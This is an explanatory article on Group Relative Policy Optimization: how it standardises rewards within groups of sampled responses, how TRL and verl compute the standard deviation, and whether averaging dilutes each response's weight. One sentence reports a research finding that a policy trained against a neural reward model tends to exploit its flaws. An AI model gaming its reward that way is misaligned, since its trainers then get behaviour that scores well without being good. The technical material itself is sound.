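# Group-relative advantage normalisation in GRPO and the weight it gives each response

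## How GRPO trains a language model from groups of scored responses

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training large language models. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in February 2024 to improve a model's mathematics, and it has since become the usual choice for training openly released reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. During training, the model answers the same question many times. GRPO makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The size of each change depends on the answer's advantage, a number GRPO computes from that group's rewards alone. Critics object that the averaging dilutes each answer's contribution to the update.

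### Policies, responses and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until an end marker comes up. In reinforcement learning the model is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The probability of a complete response $o$ to a question $q$ is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum:

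$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $o_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Because responses are sampled randomly, the same question yields different responses, some right and some wrong, and GRPO depends on that variation.

Each complete response then needs a reward, which in GRPO can come from either a reward model or a checker. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach behind the first ChatGPT models, uses a reward model, which is a second language model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. Mathematics and programming tasks can use a simpler checker, which compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1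 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, chose checkers for reasoning tasks because they had found that a policy tends to exploit the flaws of a neural reward model during a long training run.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

The goal is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}[R(q,o)]$. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, and a checker has no derivative to follow. An identity from calculus, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, gets round both difficulties by turning the gradient into an average over sampled responses:

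$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right]$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the *score* of the response, the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. Each update samples a response, computes its score, and moves the parameters along that vector in proportion to the reward.

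Raw rewards make poor weights, though. Suppose a reward model gives 11 to a good response and 10 to a mediocre one. Both numbers are positive, so both responses get a strong push upward, and only the small difference between the pushes carries any information. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. Provided $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, the expected gradient stays the same, because the subtracted part averages to zero:

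$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right] = b \sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses to a question sum to one, so an equal push on every response has no net effect. The baseline can still differ from question to question.

A baseline can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Take a toy policy with one parameter that picks between the two responses above with equal probability, so that the score is +½ for the better response and −½ for the other. Without a baseline, a single sample gives a gradient of either +5.5 or −5, and only the average over many samples approaches the true value of 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, either sample gives exactly 0.25.

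Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats baselines as the standard way to reduce noise in updates. The mean reward is a convenient baseline, but not always the best one. If the toy policy answers correctly 90% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting the mean of 0.9 raises the variance of the gradient estimate from 0.0009 to about 0.058. This happens because the score, the gradient of an answer's log-probability, is nine times as large in magnitude for the rare wrong answer as for the right one. A baseline of 0.1 would remove the variance altogether. The variance-minimising baseline is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of their scores. This is awkward to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so practitioners use the expected reward instead.

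A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline. A positive advantage means the response did better than expected, and the update makes it more likely. A negative advantage makes the response less likely.

### PPO's value model

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that RLHF made standard for language models, gets its baseline from an additional neural network, called the value model or critic. At each token, the critic uses the prompt and the response so far to predict the reward still to come, so PPO can give different tokens in the same response different advantages. If a solution goes well until an algebra error in its fourth line, an accurate critic would lower its prediction at the error, and the tokens there would get a lower advantage.

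That precision takes a lot of memory and compute. A PPO run with human feedback uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reward model, and a frozen reference copy of the policy (Shen, Luo and colleagues, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). Training updates the policy and the critic, which are usually about the same size. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that removing the critic roughly halves the memory and compute of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) puts GRPO's memory needs at about 60% of PPO's.

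The other difficulty is the critic's accuracy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, that a reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at each earlier token. Shen and colleagues add that sparse or right-or-wrong rewards give the critic noisy targets, and its errors then pass into the advantages. Lambert says part of the difficulty is that the field has no settled way to build a value function from a language model.

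### GRPO's objective, term by term

GRPO drops the critic and estimates the expected reward by brute force. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and takes the group's mean as the baseline. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

The group mean includes the response's own reward, so the two are not strictly independent, but Lambert shows that this only shrinks the centred reward by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, compared with using the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline. In the basic version, every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, whereas PPO estimates an advantage for each token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this shared advantage to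 GRPO's two assumptions, that only the finished output is rewarded and that the baseline is the group mean.

The advantages enter an objective that Shao and colleagues adapted from PPO and that training tries to maximise:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathcal{J}_i\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{J}_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon) A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t} \Big\}$$

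$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})}$$

The context $c_{i,t}$ is the question followed by everything in response $i$ before token $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ runs over questions from the training set and groups of responses to them. The outer factor $1/G$ averages over the group, so sampling more responses per question does not by itself make the update larger.

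The factor $1/|o_i|$ in $\mathcal{J}_i$, the contribution of response $i$, averages over the tokens of that response. Each token in a 1,000-token response therefore has a tenth of the weight it would have in a 100-token response with the same advantage. Lambert notes that this division comes from common programming practice and is not part of the formal derivation. The DeepSeek-R1 paper, the successor to *DeepSeekMath*, writes the objective without it. According to *G3PO* (2026), later critics linked the division to a bias that lengthens incorrect responses.

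The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that generated the group. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several update steps on one batch. The ratio equals 1 at the first step. After that, the current policy differs from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the ratio corrects for the difference.

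Clipping limits how far those repeated steps can go. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 under the old policy stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12, if the response has a positive advantage, or falls below 0.08, if the advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so if an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back. The value of $\varepsilon$ varies widely in practice. Guo and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 10$ in one stage of training DeepSeek-R1, which puts the upper limit on the probability ratio at 11 and the lower limit at −9, which a ratio can never reach. They warned that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one risks instability.

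The last term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. Shao and colleagues estimate the divergence at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

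with both probabilities taken at token $t$ of response $i$. The expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. PPO for language models normally subtracts its KL penalty from the reward; GRPO puts it directly into the objective, so that the advantage depends on rewards alone. According to Lambert, many recent training runs for reasoning switch the penalty off entirely.

Without the KL term, and at the first update step, where every ratio is 1, the gradient for one question reduces to

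$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

This is the policy gradient, except that $A_i$ replaces the raw reward and each response's term is divided by its length. A response's influence on the update depends on its advantage, its length, the size of its group, and the scores of its tokens.

### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

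Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The policy generated 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens each for every question, and a learned reward model scored them. The KL coefficient was 0.04. The policy was updated only once after each round of sampling, so the ratio stayed at 1 and the clip had no effect.

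Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.9% to 88.2% and on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. It also rose on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the training data, from 84.6% to 88.8%. These results compare the model before and after training, so they show that the whole procedure worked on this model, but not how much the group baseline or the division by the standard deviation contributed.

DeepSeekMath uses relative rewards because they avoid the need for a critic and because reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. In the usual set-up, the predicted probability that people prefer response $w$ to response $l$ depends only on the difference $R_w - R_l$. Adding 5 to every reward for one question leaves those predictions unchanged, so the absolute level means little, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. This is a weaker argument for dividing by the standard deviation,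 because the comparisons do carry information about how large the differences are. It also doesn't apply to a checker that gives 1 or 0, because those scores mean the same thing for every question.

GRPO became famous when Guo and colleagues used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, with rule-based rewards and 16 responses per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In April 2026, *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) called GRPO the most popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning tasks, although Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a shift that year towards training separate specialist models and merging them by distillation. The methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also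 remain largely unpublished.

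## From rewards to advantages: the arithmetic of one group

GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, which is called *centring*, and then dividing by the group's standard deviation. The two steps together are called *standardisation*. They affect how much a response counts in different ways, and much of the argument about dilution depends on distinguishing them.

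### Eight responses to one question

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right once. The checker returns 1 for the correct response and 0 for the other seven, so the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. Subtracting this mean from each reward gives 0.875 for the correct response and −0.125 for each wrong one.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. To find it, square the eight centred rewards, average the squares and take the square root:

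$$\text{std} = \sqrt{\frac{0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.109375} \approx 0.331$$

Dividing 0.875 by 0.331 gives the correct response an advantage of about 2.65, or exactly $\sqrt{7}$. Each wrong response gets −0.125 divided by 0.331, which is about −0.38, or $-1/\sqrt{7}$.

If four of the eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. If seven are correct, this reverses the first case, and each correct response gets +0.38 while the single wrong one gets −2.65. A correct response can therefore have seven times the advantage in one group that it has in another, although its reward is 1 in both.

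### General formulas for right-or-wrong rewards

Let $k$ be the number of correct responses in a group of $G$, and let $\mu = k/G$ be the fraction correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\mu$ is also the mean reward. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the mean of the squared rewards is $\mu$ as well. The variance, which is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, is then $\mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$, and the standard deviation is its square root. The two possible advantages follow directly:

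$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-\mu}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}}$$

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give the same result in terms of counts. A correct response gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, the square root of the number of wrong responses per correct one, and a wrong response gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. With two correct out of eight, there are three wrong responses for each correct one, so a correct response gets $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

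For a group of eight, the formulas give these values:

| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Centred reward, correct | Centred reward, wrong | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.484 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.375 | −0.625 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
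| 6 | 0.433 | 0.250 | −0.750 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.331 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome always gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude, and the two magnitudes multiply to 1. The table leaves out groups with zero or eight correct responses. These are *unanimous groups*, in which all responses receive the same reward, so every centred reward is zero and so is every advantage.

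The fraction $\mu$, computed from the sampled responses, estimates the *solve rate* $p$, the probability that the current policy answers the question correctly. With only eight samples, the estimate can be far from $p$.

### Properties that hold for any rewards

Several rules follow from the definition of standardisation alone, so they apply to graded rewards as well as to 0 and 1.

The advantages in a group sum to zero. The centred rewards sum to the total reward minus $G$ times the mean, which is zero because the mean is the total divided by $G$. Dividing every term by the standard deviation leaves the sum at zero. With one correct response out of eight, the correct response has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each, which sum to zero up to rounding.

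If the rewards in a group are not all equal, the squares of the advantages sum to $G$. By the definition of the standard deviation, the squared centred rewards sum to $G \times \text{std}^2$, and standardisation divides each of them by $\text{std}^2$. In a group of eight with one correct response, the squared advantage is 7 for the correct response and 1/7 for each of the other seven, which sum to 8. With four correct responses, all eight squares are 1. The root-mean-square advantage in such groups is therefore always 1, however hard the question is.

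Together these two rules put a ceiling on any single advantage. Suppose one response has advantage $a$. The other $G-1$ advantages must then sum to $-a$. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the squares of the others add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. All the squares together come to $G$, which means

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

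A response reaches the ceiling when all the others have equal rewards, as when it is the only correct response or the only wrong one. The ceiling is 2.65 in a group of eight, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states the ceiling alongside the other two rules and shows that it holds however extreme one reward becomes.

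Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes nothing. If each reward $r_i$ becomes $c\,r_i + d$ with $c > 0$, the mean becomes $c$ times the old mean plus $d$. Subtracting it removes $d$ and leaves each centred reward multiplied by $c$. The standard deviation is also $c$ times as large, so $c$ cancels. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, rewrite the advantage in a way that makes this visible:

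$$A_i = \frac{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_i - r_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{m}(r_j - r_m)^2}}$$

This formula contains only differences between rewards. The numerator is the average amount by which response $i$'s reward exceeds the rewards in its group, and the denominator measures how much the group's rewards differ from one another. For rewards of 0 and 1, the expression under the root is the number of pairs with one right and one wrong response, divided by $G^2$. This is 7/64 when one of eight responses is correct and 16/64 when four are.

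A checker could therefore give +1 and −1, or 10 and 0, and GRPO would compute the same advantages as for 1 and 0. Fatemi and colleagues gave PPO a reward of +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for a missing box, but used 1 and 0 for GRPO. Replacing GRPO's 0 with −0.5 would not have changed the advantages. Using all three levels could have changed them, because standardisation preserves the relative spacing of the rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give a different pattern of advantages from 0, 0.9 and 1.

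In a group of two, the better response gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 whenever their rewards differ, as Vojnovic and Yun point out. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

### How training libraries compute the standard deviation

The calculation above finds the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by $G$. Statisticians often divide by $G-1$ instead when they estimate the spread of a large population from a small sample, because deviations from the sample's own mean tend to be slightly too small. Dividing by $G-1$ gives a larger standard deviation, which multiplies every advantage by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, or about 0.935 for a group of eight. In that group, a lone correct response gets 2.47 instead of 2.65, and an even split gives ±0.94 instead of ±1. For any group size, the squared advantages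 then sum to $G-1$, and the largest possible advantage becomes $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$.

Theoretical papers on GRPO mostly use $G$ as the divisor in the standard deviation, but two common open-source training libraries use $G-1$. Both *grpo_trainer.py* in Hugging Face's TRL library and the corresponding code in verl call PyTorch's standard-deviation function with its default setting, which divides by $G-1$. Yamani's *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, a chapter of a Hugging Face course, shows that this default gives 0.5774 for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, whereas dividing by $G$ would give 0.5. For the same reason, the advantages in the chapter's example of eight responses with four correct are ±0.94.

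Within a training run of fixed group size, the choice hardly matters, because it multiplies every advantage by the same number, which a change in the learning rate can offset. But it can distort comparisons between group sizes at the same learning rate. The factor is 0.71 for groups of two and 0.99 for groups of 64, which alone makes the larger groups' advantages about 40% bigger relative to the smaller groups'.

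The standard deviation with a $G-1$ denominator is undefined for a group of one. In that case verl sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the advantage is the raw reward, with no baseline subtracted.

When every response in a group gets the same reward, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Vojnovic and Yun define the advantage as zero in this case. TRL and verl also get zero, because they add a small constant to the denominator (0.0001 in TRL and 0.000001 in verl). In a group of eight with both 0 and 1 rewards, TRL's larger constant shrinks the advantages by less than 0.03%.

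The constant matters only when the rewards are almost identical. Suppose a reward model gives one response 0.5001 and the other seven 0.5000. Without a constant, the $G-1$ version would give the first response the maximum advantage of 2.47. TRL's constant is nearly three times the standard deviation of these rewards, so it cuts the advantage to 0.65, while verl's leaves it at 2.41. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 would bring both back to almost 2.47, so the scale of the rewards does affect the advantages when the gaps are very small. Reducing the advantage in such cases may do no harm, since a gap of 0.0001 between two scores is unlikely to mean much.

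### Centring and the leave-one-out baseline

Each response's own reward is included in the group's mean, so centring seems to put good responses at a disadvantage. In the group with one correct response, that response raises the mean from 0 to 0.125, which lowers its centred reward from 1 to 0.875.

An alternative is to compare each response with the mean of the others, the *leave-one-out* baseline $b_i$. Because $b_i$ doesn't depend on response $i$, subtracting it from that response's reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The method is usually called RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), after the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE. *Back to Basics* (2024), which tested it on language models trained with human feedback, credits it to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues.

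Lambert's constant factor between the two baselines takes one line to prove. The group's total reward is $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, and dividing it by $G$ gives the mean, so

$$r_i - \text{mean} = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

In the example, the leave-one-out baseline is 0 for the correct response and 1/7 for each wrong one. Subtracting these baselines from the rewards gives 1 and −1/7, and multiplying by 7/8 gives the earlier values of 0.875 and −0.125. Including a response's own reward in its baseline therefore shrinks its centred reward by an eighth. This fraction is the same for every response, so their relative weights don't change. The reduction is half in a group of two and less than 2% in a group of 64.

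This is literally dilution, but raising the learning rate by a factor of $G/(G-1)$ undoes it. The RLOO code in verl makes the same correction by multiplying the centred reward by $G/(G-1)$.

The leave-one-out differences are a fixed positive multiple of the centred rewards. Standardisation cancels any positive factor shared by the whole group, so standardising the leave-one-out differences gives exactly GRPO's advantages. The objection that a good response raises the mean it is compared with therefore has no force against full GRPO, and very little against centring alone.

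### What the division changes

Within a group, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every centred reward by the same number, so it preserves their order and ratios. The multiplier varies between groups. For eight responses, it is 2 when four are correct, 2.31 when two or six are, and 3.02 when one or seven are. The most lopsided of these groups therefore gain about 50% in weight relative to evenly split ones. Larger groups allow a wider range. With 64 responses, the multiplier is 8.06 when one is correct and still 2 when half are.

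In the table for eight responses, a lone correct response has seven times the advantage of a correct response in a group with seven correct. This factor of seven comes entirely from subtracting the baseline. The centred rewards, 0.875 and 0.125, already differ by that factor, and the division multiplies both by 3.02.

Dividing by the standard deviation does matter when one of the groups being compared is evenly split. A lone correct response has 1.75 times the centred reward of a correct response in an even split, but 2.65 times its advantage. The division also increases the relative weight of responses in the majority. When seven responses are correct, each has a quarter of the centred reward of a correct response in an even split, but 38% of its advantage.

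The sums of squares show the same change for whole groups. After centring alone, the squares add up to 0.875 in a group with one correct response and to 2 in an even split. After division they add up to 8 in both. Centring lets a group's total weight grow with the disagreement among its rewards, and division gives every mixed group the same total. (The actual size of the update also depends on the responses' scores, which can reinforce or cancel one another.)

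No single learning rate can undo the division by the standard deviation, because the multiplier depends on the rewards. The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged does not cover this division either, because it applies to subtracting a number that is independent of the response, and the divisor depends partly on the response's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that division is the only part of standardisation that changes the objective.

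Libraries therefore let users control the division separately. In verl it is on by default, and NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* has one setting for the leave-one-out baseline and another for normalising the rewards. The drawback of turning the division off, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL, is that the size of the updates then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. A checker that gives 10 for a correct answer produces centred rewards ten times as large as one that gives 1.

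TRL also offers a compromise that subtracts each group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the whole batch, which covers many questions. Because all the groups in the batch share one divisor, this removes the overall scale of the rewards but lets an evenly split group keep the larger total weight that centring gave it.

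## How much one response counts within its group

The claim that GRPO's averaging dilutes individual responses combines complaints from several papers. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that wording, stating that on hard questions the negative advantages are "diluted across the majority" of responses. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes positive advantages that shrink towards zero as the policy improves. According to *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sampling more responses per question adds less and less to the update. *Selective Rollout* (2026) attributes the dilution to the average over the training batch, where responses with zero advantage still count in the denominator.

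For right-or-wrong rewards, the calculation makes some responses count for less and others for much more, so it would be false to say that averaging weakens every response. None of these papers makes that claim.

### The outer average, the group mean and the fixed sum of squares

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* points out that, because all tokens of a response share one advantage, each response contributes a single number times a single direction to the update. Ignoring the division by length, the number is $A_i/G$ and the direction is the response's score, which is the gradient of its log-probability.

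Because of the $1/G$, moving from groups of eight to groups of 64 divides every response's factor by eight. But larger groups also contain more responses of each kind. If the policy solves a question one time in eight, a typical group of eight has one correct response, which contributes $\sqrt{7}/8$, or 0.33, times its score. A typical group of 64 has eight correct responses, which contribute 0.041 each and 0.33 together. The question's overall effect on the policy therefore stays as strong and becomes less noisy.

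*Selective Rollout* calculates that if half the responses in a batch have zero advantage, the gradient is half what the other responses would produce alone. With rewards of 0 and 1, this reduction comes only from groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, because every response in a mixed group has a nonzero advantage.

Subtracting the mean weakens whichever outcome is common, because a correct response's centred reward equals the fraction of the group that is wrong.

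The squared advantages in every mixed group sum to $G$, so one response can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose a group of eight has one correct response, and the checker then accepts a second that it had wrongly rejected. The first correct response's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.73, and each remaining wrong response's advantage goes from −0.38 to −0.58, although those responses have not changed. The first response loses 35% of its weight. It would lose only 14% with centring alone, so dividing by the standard deviation makes this response's weight depend more on the rest of the group.

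Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, observed this dependence with a language model as the grader. They took groups of responses from a GRPO run and had the same grader score each response twice. The changes in the advantages were correlated within each group, because a new score for one response moved the mean and standard deviation that all of them share. Some pairs of gradings produced updates in partly opposite directions.

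*NGRPO* (2025) uses the same dependence by adding an imaginary response with the highest possible reward to every group before standardising. This is meant to give responses in groups with no correct response a negative advantage, so that the policy can learn from them too. As a side effect, it reduces the weight of a lone correct response. In a group of eight, that response's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76 (using the $G-1$ standard deviation), and the advantage of each wrong response moves from −0.35 to −0.50.

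### A lone correct response with and without the division

Bay and Yearick derive a compact formula for what a whole group contributes to the update. Let $k$ of the $G$ responses be correct, with average score $\bar{s}_+$, and let the wrong ones have average score $\bar{s}_-$. Putting the two possible advantages into the sum gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

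where $s_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, every advantage is $\sigma$ times what it was, and the update becomes $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$.

The formula also gives the weight of each response. The correct responses divide a total weight of $\sigma$ equally, so each contributes $\sigma/k$ times its score, and each wrong response contributes $-\sigma/(G-k)$ times its score. When only one response is correct, its weight is

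$$\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} \text{ with standardisation}, \qquad \frac{G-1}{G^2} \text{ with centring alone}$$

| Group size | Raw reward divided by $G$ | Centring alone | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.242 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.124 |

In a group of 64, a lone correct response counts eight times as much with standardisation as with centring alone. Its weight is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group size with standardisation, and to the group size itself with centring alone. Going from eight responses to 64 divides its weight by 2.7 with standardisation and by 7.1 with centring alone.

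When rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is at most ½, so dividing by it at least doubles the size of an advantage. Any reduction in a response's weight comes from subtracting the group mean and from the factor $1/G$.

Doubling the advantages in every group only changes the learning rate, though, so a group split evenly between right and wrong answers is the fairer benchmark. Compared with that, dividing by the standard deviation increases a response's weight by at most about 50% in groups of eight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of GRPO for recommender systems, treats this increase as harmless for 0/1 rewards.

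A lone correct response has half of its group's total weight, whatever the group size, because the advantages sum to zero and the total is counted with signs ignored. The wrong responses split the other half equally. In a group of eight, each of the seven wrong responses gets a fourteenth of the total, and in a group of 64, each of the 63 gets less than a hundredth.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that correct responses to hard questions still get too little weight. When a group contains a correct response to a hard question, its solve rate overstates how often the policy solves that question, so the success looks less unusual than it is. If the true solve rate is 5%, standardising with that rate would give a correct response an advantage of 4.36, but a group of eight can give at most 2.65.

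### Cancellation between similar responses

Chang and colleagues' complaint concerns the directions of the responses as well as their weights. They write each response's score as the group's average score plus a remainder, $s_i = \bar{s} + \delta_i$. Because the advantages sum to zero, the average part drops out:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)\bar{s} + \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i \delta_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i \delta_i$$

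If all the responses had the same score, the update would be zero, however many there were.

Dividing the squared length of the summed contributions by the sum of their squared lengths measures how much the contributions cancel. This ratio equals the number of responses when all contributions are identical, 1 when they are at right angles, and close to 0 when they nearly cancel. As the group grew from two responses to 256, the ratio levelled off instead of rising in proportion to group size.

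This is good evidence that extra responses bring diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that centring destroys useful signal. The average score over all possible responses is zero, so a particular group's average score is sampling noise, which a baseline is meant to remove. The GRPO update is also an average, so there is no reason to expect it to grow with the number of responses.

SALT, the remedy that Chang and colleagues propose, changes the advantages according to how the responses' gradients align. Compared with GRPO, it raised scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 29.3% to 32.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 60.7% to 64.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs. But SALT also gives extra weight to some positive advantages and not to negative ones, so the gains don't show that cancellation was the problem.

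### Common outcomes fade as accuracy changes

Cheng and colleagues examined the responses in a GRPO run before any update, with 16 responses per question. On physics questions, the policy was right 48% of the time, and the advantages formed two balanced clusters with a skewness near zero. On mathematics, with 39% accuracy, the skewness was about 0.75. On instruction-following tasks, with 16% accuracy, it reached 2.32 because most responses had a small negative advantage and the few correct ones had a large positive advantage. In a single group with 16% accuracy, the advantage would be about −0.44 for an incorrect response and 2.29 for a correct one.

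So wrong responses count for little on hard questions. Cheng and colleagues, whose paper comes closest to making the dilution charge, do not want to restore their weight. They regard small penalties spread over many different wrong attempts as noise, which may discourage attempts that were partly right. Part of their method reduces the weight of these responses further, by multiplying negative advantages by 0.2 in groups where the policy's responses are most varied. The other part halves positive advantages in groups where responses are least varied. On Intern-S1-mini, one of their two base models, the method reached an average benchmark score of 54.2, against 51.8 for the better of two rival methods that also control how varied the responses are.

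On easy questions, each correct response has only a small advantage. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO on the MATH dataset and compared its advantages before training and after 240 steps. After training, most advantages were small and non-negative, while wrong responses were rarer and had large negative ones. They call this *advantage contraction* and trace it to the formula for binary rewards. In a group of 16 with 15 correct responses, each correct one has an advantage of 0.26 and the wrong one has −3.87.

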